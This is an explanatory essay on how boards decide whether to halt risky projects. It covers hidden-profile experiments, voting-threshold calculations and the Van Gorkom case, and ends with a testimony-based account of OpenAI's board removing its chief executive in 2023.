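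In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked university students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of the 18 four-person groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although their members still had all the facts between them and knew that others might have information they lacked. In one version of the experiment, discussion strengthened the error, and support for candidate B rose from 61% of students before it to 75% afterwards.

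In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. If the figure compares odds, as is usual in such analyses, a group that would succeed 80% of the time with full information would succeed about 33% of the time with a hidden profile.

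Better motivation does not seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups whose members had a financial incentive to find the best option still chose a worse one most of the time. Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that the quality of a group's decision depended on how much unshared information its members discussed, and that repeating shared facts made no difference.

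These experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the researchers deliberately gave the decisive facts to individual members instead of the whole group. Nobody knows how often real boards face this problem. But every director gets the same facts from a briefing pack written by managers, while a warning an engineer gives in a private conversation reaches only one of them. A board that opens new channels to staff may therefore create hidden profiles unless directors pass on what they hear.

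### Why directors keep doubts to themselves

Members may also know the same worrying facts and say nothing because each thinks the others aren't worried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Suppose six of nine directors doubt a project, but each will speak only after someone else has. Nobody speaks, so each of the six concludes that no one else has doubts.

The best evidence from real boards is a survey of outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized American companies. In *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, Westphal and Bednar (2005) found that directors of struggling companies tended to underestimate how many colleagues shared their concerns about strategy. They were then less likely to raise those concerns, and the board was less likely to change course. The survey cannot prove that silence caused the inaction, but it measured directors'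 private opinions, which minutes rarely record.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes an example from Denver in the 1990s. A board member of a public health group proposed running a needle exchange illegally. The others disliked the idea but sat through months of planning meetings before the vice president, Mary Seawell, objected. Several colleagues immediately agreed with her. The dispute that followed helped break up the group, so members who fear the consequences of speaking up are sometimes right.

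Directors also stay silent out of deference to the chief executive or to colleagues they respect. A director may know that others have doubts and still not want to be the one who objects. The economist Nadya Malenko cites a 1989 survey in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position, often because they feared looking incompetent or uninformed. She also quotes a director who explained his or her approval of a controversial loan by saying it was "hard to sit in a room and disagree with people you respect". According to the textbook chapter *Understanding the “Sociology” of the Board*, directors who repeatedly vote against their peers may face questions about whether they have a hidden agenda.

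Deference can also change what the chief executive believes. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, argue that flattery and agreement from directors and managers make high-status chief executives overconfident. A deferential board may then treat the chief executive's confidence as evidence that the project is sound, even though the board's own agreement helped produce that confidence. Some deference is reasonable because the chief executive usually knows the business better than part-time directors, but it is least useful when the board is judging whether the chief executive has misjudged a risk.

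### Commitment to a failing project

Boards deciding whether to halt a project have usually approved it earlier, and the same textbook chapter describes an unstated rule on many boards against re-examining past decisions. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in.

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between two divisions of an imaginary company. Some chose a division to fund and then learned that it had done badly, while others learned that a predecessor had made that choice. Students who had chosen the division themselves gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, and the others gave it about $9 million. In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled the later research and confirmed that both personal responsibility and money already spent make people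 more likely to persist.

Most of this work studies individuals in invented situations, but some evidence comes from real companies. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that the banks recognized more of their bad loans after senior managers left. New managers could acknowledge the losses without admitting a mistake of their own.

Continuing a project can be the right choice even when it will lose money overall. Suppose a company has spent $90 million on a product that needs another $10 million and should then bring in $30 million. Finishing it is worth $20 million from that point. If a new test reveals an expected harm of $25 million, finishing is worth minus $5 million and the board should stop. The $90 million is gone either way, but directors will have to explain it to shareholders.

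### Groupthink and its critics

The best-known theory of bad group decisions is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972. He compared American foreign-policy failures, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, with successes such as the Marshall Plan. According to the summary in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002), groupthink is most likely in a close-knit, isolated group that is under stress and has a directive leader and poor procedures. Members then censor their doubts, put pressure on dissenters and wrongly believe that everyone agrees. As a result, they consider too few options and make no contingency plans.

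Janis chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, which made it easy to find warning signs in the failures and overlook them in the successes. Experiments have given his full theory of groupthink little support. In 1977 Matie Flowers varied how well group members knew each other and whether the leader encouraged open discussion. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but closeness made no clear difference. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed historical accounts of government decisions and similarly found that symptoms of groupthink were associated with poor procedures but not with cohesion.

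Other evidence suggests that closeness among members can help. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that directors were most likely to misread each other when they had few friendships on the board and came from different backgrounds. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found in *Group composition and decision making* that when members held different clues to a crime puzzle, groups containing acquaintances identified the right suspect more often than groups of strangers. Groups of strangers did better when everyone had the same clues. Both findings concern ties among members rather than a director's ties to the chief executive.

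Janis's list of procedural faults is therefore more useful than his claim that close-knit groups are prone to error. His theory of groupthink also fits some famous cases poorly. Many people cite the Thiokol caucus before the Challenger launch as an example, although two engineers there argued openly against launching.

### What deadlines do

Steven Karau and Janice Kelly proposed in 1992 that time pressure focuses group members on whatever seems most central to the task. This can help when the most prominent facts favor the right decision, but it should lead to worse decisions in a hidden profile, where those facts favor the wrong one.

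The experiments partly support this. Karau, in *Group interaction and group decision-making*, had groups of three choose which of two drugs a company should market. Time pressure led to worse decisions, but only when members' initial information strongly favoured the wrong drug. Kelly and Karau found almost the reverse in 1999. Hurried groups did worse when members mildly preferred the wrong drug, and slightly better when they strongly preferred it.

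Bowman thought the 1999 result might be due to a weakness in the experiment. The researchers had only told the hurried groups to imagine urgency, and members reported feeling little pressure. They had also told these groups to imagine reporting to the company's president, which may have made members more careful. In Bowman's own experiment, reported in *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), groups under less time pressure chose the better drug more often, and their advantage was greatest when members could consult their papers during the discussion.

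Bowman's review of earlier research cites experiments in which time pressure made group members defer more to their leader and share speaking time less equally. But mock juries followed much the same process whatever their time limit, and longer meetings did not reliably produce better decisions. More time probably helps only if members use it to raise facts they have not yet discussed.

Since a deadline can affect the outcome, directors should ask who set it and what would happen if they missed it. Some deadlines are physical, such as the last moment at which a spacecraft can reach its target. Others are negotiating tactics or dates that management has already announced. In *Is a meeting worth the time*, Medvec, Berger and colleagues acknowledge that an executive may call a meeting to push a decision through and may not want new information. A board can also rush itself, as OpenAI's did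 when it removed the chief executive in November 2023.

### A company sold in two hours

The best-known legal case about a hurried board is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. It concerned the sale of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. The directors could have stopped the sale, though they were not approving a dangerous product.

Jerome Van Gorkom had been Trans Union's chief executive for more than 17 years and was approaching mandatory retirement at 65. In September 1980 he decided to look for a buyer without consulting the board. He settled on a price of $55 a share and asked the company's controller, Carl Peterson, whether a buyer who borrowed most of the money could repay it from Trans Union's cash flow. This calculation did not measure what the company was worth. On 13 September Van Gorkom took the proposal to Jay Pritzker, a takeover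 specialist he knew socially.

Pritzker agreed to the price on 18 September and demanded an answer within three days, before the London stock exchange opened on Monday. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday, 20 September, and told almost nobody what it was about. An hour beforehand he described the offer to his senior managers, and all but two opposed it. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, thought the price was too low, and his staff had estimated a range of $55 to $65 for a sale financed by borrowing.

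Nine of the ten directors attended the board meeting. Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes and did not disclose that he had proposed the $55 price himself. The directors had no written summary or valuation, and copies of the agreement arrived too late to study. Romans told them that $55 was "in the range of a fair price" but at the beginning of that range. No director asked him why. A lawyer reportedly warned that they might be sued if they refused the offer. After about two hours they approved the sale. That evening, at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season, Van Gorkom signed the agreement, which neither he nor any other director had read.

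The meeting closely resembled a hidden profile. Everyone knew that $55 was about 48% above Friday's closing price, a strong reason to accept. Peterson, who was in the room, knew how Van Gorkom had tested the price. Romans knew that most senior managers opposed the sale. A few direct questions would probably have brought out both facts.

Stockholders sued, and the trial court sided with the directors. The Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. The majority held that directors must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available before they decide, and that these directors had been grossly negligent. They had approved the sale after two hours, without notice of the subject and "without the exigency of a crisis or emergency". The law allowed them to rely in good faith on officers' reports, but a talk about an agreement the speaker had not read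 did not count as a report.

The court did not require an outside valuation. The directors had treated the buyer's deadline as though it left them no choice, although about 36 hours remained. The court noted that they had not considered pausing the meeting until later that day or asking the buyer, Pritzker, for more time. Nobody had asked whether the finance department could assess the price before the deadline.

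The directors' defence had some force. They were experienced and already knew the company well. No rival completed a better offer in the months that followed, and holders of 69.9% of the shares voted for the sale, with 7.25% against. The court's majority answered that rival bidders had faced obstacles. The original agreement barred Trans Union from seeking other offers, and one potential bidder would not proceed unless the company first cancelled its deal with Pritzker. The price may well have been good, but the directors had no sound way of knowing that on the Saturday they approved the sale.

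*Smith v. Van Gorkom* later settled for $23.5 million, and its legal force has since weakened. According to Open Casebook's teaching edition of the case, the cost of directors' insurance rose sharply, and Delaware's legislature then let companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most companies now do so. Directors have reason to keep a record of careful deliberation, but they are unlikely to have to pay damages for a hasty decision made in good faith.

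### Remedies for group error

Some of the best-supported remedies are simple. In both Karau's and Bowman's experiments, groups did better when each member's papers showed which facts only that member had. Real directors cannot label their facts as precisely, because they do not know what their colleagues know. They can approximate this by writing down what they have learned outside the briefing pack and giving the notes to someone to compile. For the same reason, Medvec and colleagues recommend collecting information privately during the meeting, which takes only minutes.

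Members should write down facts before they reveal which way they lean. In experiments published in 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who first learned their colleagues' preferences paid less attention to the facts that followed and made worse decisions. A quick show of hands at the start of an urgent meeting may therefore do harm. Members still need to learn each other's views at some point, so that silent disagreement comes out. Westphal suggests that they write down a strategy's pros and cons anonymously and that the leader read the concerns aloud.

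Dissent also helps, though genuine dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more emotional conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that a procedure based on advocacy led groups to discuss more information.

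In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissent with role-played dissent. Groups produced more and better ideas when a member really held the minority view, perhaps because colleagues could not dismiss the objection as an act. Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from splitting support between two inferior candidates. But in a larger study of 135 groups in 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that disagreement before the discussion greatly improved the odds of solving a hidden profile, even when nobody initially favoured the right answer. Although a board cannot order its members to disagree, it can ask an engineer who objects to a project to present the case in person.

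The evidence for having the leader speak last is weaker. Flowers's experiment supports it, but her open leaders also encouraged discussion in other ways, so the order of speaking may not have caused the effect. Speaking last does little if everyone already knows what the leader wants, as they usually do when the chief executive has proposed the project. It works better for an independent chair who has not taken a position.

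In a pre-mortem, a technique popularized by psychologist Gary Klein, members imagine that the project has already failed and write down why. The idea draws on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened. The experiment did not show that the extra reasons were correct. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a pre-mortem lowered students' confidence in a plan for handling an epidemic more than listing pros and cons did. This would help an overconfident board, but lower confidence in a sound plan could lead a board to halt a project unnecessarily.

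No published trial appears to have randomly assigned any of these remedies to real boards deciding whether to halt a project. Westphal and Bednar observed real directors but did not test the remedies Westphal recommends. Grant and colleagues concluded that trial monitoring committees are less likely to make errors when all members take part and the committee systematically considers each option, but the evidence for this is indirect too.

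## Voting rules, board size and the value of a short delay

Members may still disagree after a thorough discussion, so the board needs a rule for turning their votes into a decision. The rule determines how the board trades missed dangers against false alarms.

### How many votes it should take to stop

Suppose five members judge a project independently. Each votes to stop with probability 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. On a board of n members who each vote to stop with probability q, where k votes are enough to halt the project, the chance of a halt is

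P(halt) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. If the danger is real, the chances of exactly three, four and five votes to stop are 31%, 36% and 17%, so a board that needs three votes to stop has an 84% chance of stopping.

The last column below shows the average net gain over 100 projects, three of them dangerous. As in the earlier example, going ahead brings a benefit of 10 and a real danger does harm of 400.

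| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous projects stopped | Safe projects stopped | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-member veto) | 99.8% | 67% | 315 |
| 2 | 97% | 26% | 679 |
| 3 (majority) | 84% | 6% | 723 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.7% | 411 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 17% | 0.03% | −4 |

A board that never made a mistake would gain 970, and one that cancelled all 100 projects would gain nothing. Requiring unanimity to stop a project is therefore slightly worse than cancelling them all.

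Majority rule is best here only because dangerous projects are rare. If more than about 4% were dangerous, the board would do better to stop a project on two votes, and above 27%, on one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) proves more generally that a committee facing worse projects should require more approvals. In its model, majority rule is optimal if members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and approving everything would break even on average.

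They also found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. The number of votes needed to stop a project should therefore rise too. A veto that wrongly stops 67% of safe projects on a board of five would stop 87% on a board of nine.

Any station in a NASA launch poll can veto the launch, yet most launches go ahead. One reason is that each station reports on its own system, often by checking it against written limits. If each of five stations wrongly answered "no go" 1% of the time, they would stop about 5% of safe launches.

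The best voting threshold also depends on how readily members object. According to *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019), the share of votes needed to act should lie between members' false-alarm rate and their detection rate. A simple majority often falls outside that range. Suppose directors dislike objecting, so that each votes to stop 40% of dangerous projects and 5% of safe ones. A majority of five then stops only 32% of dangerous projects, fewer than one director would alone. Two objections are strong evidence when directors rarely object, so a board that requires only two votes does better than a single director on both counts, stopping 66% of dangerous projects and 2% of safe ones.

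Sah and Stiglitz also compared committees with organizations that review projects in sequence. In a hierarchy, each level must approve a project before the next one sees it, so any level can stop it. This saves work, because higher levels never see rejected projects, but it takes longer than having everyone judge at once. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one reviewer approves it. Research ethics review works in a similar way when a sponsor can take a rejected study to another commercial ethics committee. If each committee wrongly approves 30% of dangerous studies, a sponsor that can try three will get a dangerous study approved 66% of the time.

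### When everyone relies on the same briefing

These calculations assume that members make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that all five rely on management's briefing, which omits a real danger 40% of the time. When that happens, they vote as if the project were safe. The chance that a majority stops a dangerous project is then

0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 6% ≈ 53%.

Expanding the board from five members to nine barely helps. Under majority rule, a nine-member board stops 90% of dangerous projects when the briefing is complete and 2% when it is not, or about 55% overall. No board of any size could get past 60% under majority rule, because the briefing leaves out the other dangers. Repairing the briefing would bring the original five-member board back up to 84%.

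With the same values as before and 3% of projects dangerous, repairing the briefing is worth about 3.6 per project. Adding four members is worth about 0.6, and more than half of that comes from fewer false alarms. A board with money for either should usually spend it on better information.

Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading, which is normally below 100%. Adding jurors helps correct individual misreadings of the evidence but cannot fix evidence that is misleading.

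Unanimous agreement therefore offers only limited reassurance. If a project starts with a 3% chance of danger, a unanimous vote to proceed lowers that to about 1.2%, and a unanimous vote of 100 members would lower it no further. If the possible harm were 1,000 instead of 400, the threshold for stopping would be 1%, so even unanimous approval could not justify going ahead. Dietrich and List reached a similar conclusion about criminal trials, where even a unanimous jury of ten million might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

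The example assumes worse conditions than many real boards face, because no director has another source of information or questions a briefing that is suspiciously free of problems. One director who hears directly from an engineer could change the result by telling the others. The 40% figure is also invented, and real boards rarely know how often their briefings leave out something important.

### Why members may vote against their own judgment

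So far every member has voted according to their own evidence. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that people who want only the right outcome may have reason to vote against it. They considered a jury that must be unanimous to convict, where one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. A juror who leans towards innocence may reason that, if their vote matters, everyone else has seen signs of guilt, and so vote guilty too. As a result, juries can convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule.

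A launch that needs a "go" from everyone has the same structure. Suppose one of the five members sees a sign of danger in a project with a 3% prior risk. That sign alone raises the estimated risk to about 10%, well above the 2.5% threshold for stopping. But this member's veto matters only if the other four vote to go ahead. If they vote on their own evidence, their approval lowers the estimate to 0.2%, so the member should let the launch proceed.

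If everyone ignored warnings, though, a "go" vote from colleagues would carry no information. In the model's equilibrium, members therefore act on a warning only about 54% of the time. The board then stops 91% of dangerous projects instead of 99.8%, and 43% of safe ones instead of 67%. The net gain over 100 projects rises from 315 to 439 because the original veto was too strict. But a board that adopted the veto to catch nearly every dangerous project would be less safe than it thought. Under majority rule, with the same numbers, no member gains by voting against the evidence.

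People in experiments do vote strategically to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) studied groups of three and six and found that many participants voted to convict under unanimity even when their own information pointed to innocence. Yet the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, also found strategic voting, but generally less than the theory predicts.

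Discussion weakens the problem, because members can learn what others know without inferring it from a vote. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) showed that if jurors can communicate first, or if a split jury leads to a mistrial, voting on one's own evidence can be the best strategy. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. In experiments published in 2011, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv found that voting rules made much less difference when groups could talk before voting. A board that votes by email gets less of this benefit than one that talks for an hour first.

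Majority rule with a separate veto may also help. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe found in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* that it outperformed plain unanimity. Members can vote "no" to register a doubt and save the veto for a danger they are confident about. The researchers' description of the veto seemed to affect how people used it, so a board should state what a veto is for.

### Board size and ties

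Some of the clearest evidence on group size comes from medicine, where researchers can check each judgment against the truth. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. They drew groups at random and combined the members' separate judgments by computer. On average, one radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer and 34% of those without for further tests. Depending on the number of votes required, groups of five could either recall 86% of the women with cancer with about as many false alarms, or recall only 23% of those without while finding about as many cancers. The gains levelled off at around nine readers.

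If the radiologists' errors had been independent, a simple majority of five would have found 91% of cancers and recalled only 21% of healthy women. The real groups did much worse, presumably because some images mislead almost everyone. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* tested majority votes on spine X-rays. Groups of every size from three to nine gave fewer false alarms than individuals, but detection clearly improved only with seven or nine readers.

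These readers never met, so the studies leave out the drawbacks of a large meeting, such as members who stay silent. The evidence for company boards is less direct. In 1996 David Yermack found that large American companies with smaller boards had higher market valuations. In 2008 Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen found that complex companies seemed to do better with larger boards, perhaps because they need more kinds of advice. Neither study measured whether boards stopped the right projects. The radiologists' groups had improved substantially by five members and gained little beyond nine, and according to the DAMOCLES study of trial committees, some people hesitate to speak in groups of 12 or more. The evidence therefore weakly favours boards of about five to nine members for decisions to halt.

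A board with an even number of members can also tie. On a four-member panel, the size of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2025, members with the abilities assumed above would split two to two on 26% of dangerous projects. If a tie lets the project go ahead, the panel stops 65% of dangerous projects and 3% of safe ones. If a tie stops the project, the panel stops 92% and 18%. The tie rule therefore matters more on such a panel than adding a fifth member would. An absence or recusal can leave a five-member board with four voters, so its rules also need to cover ties.

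Boards can also deadlock when their members disagree about what should replace a policy. Jason Donaldson, Nadya Malenko and Giorgia Piacentino showed in a 2020 model that directors may keep a policy they all consider the worst available. Each fears that if the board adopts a new policy now, the others will block the one he or she comes to prefer later. A temporary halt may avoid some of this deadlock, because directors can agree to stop for a week without agreeing on what comes next.

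### Waiting as a third choice

A vote between launching and cancelling leaves out the option of a hold. With the same benefit of 10 and harm of 400, and a 2% chance that the danger is real, launching now is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and cancelling is worth 0. Suppose that a one-week check would find a real danger half the time, and that the delay subtracts 1 from the expected value.

The check finds a danger in 1% of cases, and the board cancels. In the other 99% it launches, which brings an average benefit of 9.9. An undetected danger remains in 1% of all cases, which brings an expected harm of 4. The delay reduces the value by 1, so waiting is worth 9.9 − 4 − 1 = 4.9, more than twice as much as launching now.

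In general, let d be the chance that the check finds a real danger and c the cost of the delay. Each danger found saves the harm L but gives up the benefit B, so waiting beats launching now when

pd(L − B) > c.

In the example, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 390 = 3.9, which exceeds the delay's cost of 1. Waiting can also beat cancelling. At a 3% risk, the simple threshold rule favours cancelling, but the same one-week hold is worth 2.85. With these numbers, a hold is the best choice when the risk is between about 0.5% and 4.4%, so members whose risk estimates differ widely within that range can still agree to wait.

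Sometimes a hold also removes the danger, as a warmer afternoon might have done for Challenger's O-rings. The same formula works if d includes the chance that waiting makes the project safe. A hold that does so is worth slightly more, because the project keeps its benefit.

A board's voting rule affects how long it deliberates. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee whose members can vote at any time or keep gathering information. In the model, impatient members can end deliberation early more easily under majority rule. Rules that require more agreement lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. A board might therefore require a majority to cancel a project but let fewer members, or even one, order a short hold. In the example, the loss from a mistaken hold is 1, compared with 10 for wrongly cancelling a safe project.

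### When waiting is a mistake

A delay is worthwhile only if the check can find enough of the real dangers, which in the original 2% example means at least about 13%. The formula also assumes that the check never flags a safe project as dangerous. If it wrongly flagged 10% of safe projects and the board cancelled each one, the value of waiting would fall from 4.9 to 3.9. Before ordering a hold, members should therefore ask what the check could find and which result would change their decision.

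Waiting is also the wrong choice if the loss from the delay exceeds 3.9, as it might when a spacecraft would miss its launch window and have to wait two years for the next one. But managers who want to proceed often supply the estimate of this loss, so the board should check it as carefully as it checks the estimate of the danger.

Repeated holds are harder to judge because each delay can look small. Suppose that each further week of delay loses 1 unit of value, and that each check would find half of the dangers the earlier ones missed. After one clean check, the remaining risk is about 1%, and a second week is worth 1.97 units, more than the delay loses. After two clean checks, the risk is about 0.5%, and a third week is worth 0.99 units, slightly less than the delay loses, so the board should launch. If the second check misses the same dangers as the first, even the second week is wasted.

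Ten weekly holds would use up the project's benefit of 10, even though nobody had voted to cancel it. Opponents who lack the votes to stop a project could use a series of extensions as a veto. A fixed end date prevents this only if the board must vote again to extend the hold and those who want more time must name the new evidence they expect to get.

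## How OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023 and was reversed

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they agreed to bring him back, although no court had overturned their decision.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later started a rival company. Witnesses gave depositions in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. Their sworn testimony is better evidence than the anonymous accounts that circulated in 2023. But the witnesses were recalling events about two years old, several had money or a reputation at stake, and lawyers chose which deposition passages the jury heard.

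### A nonprofit board with a valuable company beneath it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, benefits everyone. In early emails to Musk, which appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman called a planned safety board the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He also wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise human safety, so the default would have been no release. In 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling several of its directors beforehand.

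Donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment and give employees a stake. The nonprofit's board controlled this company. In a 2018 term sheet, OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and told them the directors owed duties only to the nonprofit.

By 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) recounts a filing by Musk's lawyers, according to which Microsoft's latest agreement gave it 49% of the profits and rights to everything OpenAI developed short of AGI.

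Three of the board's nine members had left during 2023, for separate reasons. Three of the remaining six worked at OpenAI: Altman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

These departures made the dismissal possible. They shrank the board from nine members to six, which lowered the majority from five votes to four, the number of directors other than Altman and Brockman. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Any one of the four directors could still have blocked the removal by refusing to join.

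The directors had tried to fill the vacancies and failed. According to Heath, they considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman delayed the process, generally proposed people with a commercial startup background, and contributed significantly to the deadlock. The board was so closely divided that a single appointment could have decided later votes.

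The three outside directors held no shares in OpenAI, which protected their judgment from financial pressure, but they also would not share the losses their decision might cause. Employees had a great deal to lose. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated during the crisis that compensating them for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Spread evenly over about 770 employees, $25 billion would be more than $30 million each, although the real distribution was surely very uneven. A pending share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion would have let many of them sell some of their equity.

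### What directors say Altman did not tell them

McCauley agreed under questioning that six incidents had contributed to the decision. In her account, Altman

- did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release in November 2022;
- did not disclose that a test of the GPT-4 model had gone ahead in India without a safety review;
- wrongly told directors that three enhancements to GPT-4 had all passed safety review;
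- wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need that review;
- delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board; and
- falsely reported that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.

An internal deployment safety board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to assess models before release, was responsible for the reviews. It was separate from the board of directors.

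Four of the six incidents concern what directors heard about releases and safety reviews. The directors complained that they could not judge whether a model was too dangerous to release if the chief executive's statements were unreliable. None of these incidents involved a claim that a particular model was too dangerous.

Toner had said before the trial that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", a remark quoted in the headline of Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. In her deposition, she said this had not surprised her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. But Shivon Zilis, a director until early 2023 and the mother of several of Musk's children, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

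OpenAI's later directors answered in 2024 that ChatGPT had been a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Few people at the company expected it to become a major product. That explains why nobody thought a formal vote necessary, but the company could easily have told the directors by email.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 with users in India through its Bing search engine before the deployment safety board had reviewed the model. The test was one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. A limited test may have posed little danger, but it showed that a partner could release a model to the public before it was reviewed.

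The most direct evidence came from the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the deployment safety board. She then spoke to Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. Asked whether Altman had told the truth, she said no. Her evidence on this point is stronger than most of what reached the directors because she heard from both men herself, but it cannot show whether Altman lied or misunderstood legal advice.

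It is less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo was released without a safety review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had done this. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified on that assumption. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. But Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. Murati's testimony mainly supports the separate allegation of a false statement.

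Directors also had complaints unrelated to safety. Altman sat on the board as someone with no financial interest in the company, but Toner testified that he owned OpenAI's startup fund and that directors learned this only after D'Angelo asked questions. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo leave because a Quora product used other companies' AI models. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively.

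Altman disputes this account. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider, and he said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He also told the jury that he considered himself honest and trustworthy (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Some of the incidents could be misunderstandings, but the claim about Toner is harder to explain that way, because McCauley knew whether she had said it.

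### A 52-page memo with one main source

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. After further conversations, the outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence. He thought it was probably D'Angelo who asked whether he had screenshots.

In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote a memo about Brockman. In court he said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

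Murati supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots and many of its claims. She told Sutskever about one allegation concerning Altman's previous job that she had heard from Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to a colleague who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. When a lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him.

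The memo suggested several people the directors might want to interview. Sutskever did not recall discussing such interviews with the other directors. He said in 2025 that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand reports should lead to further investigation.

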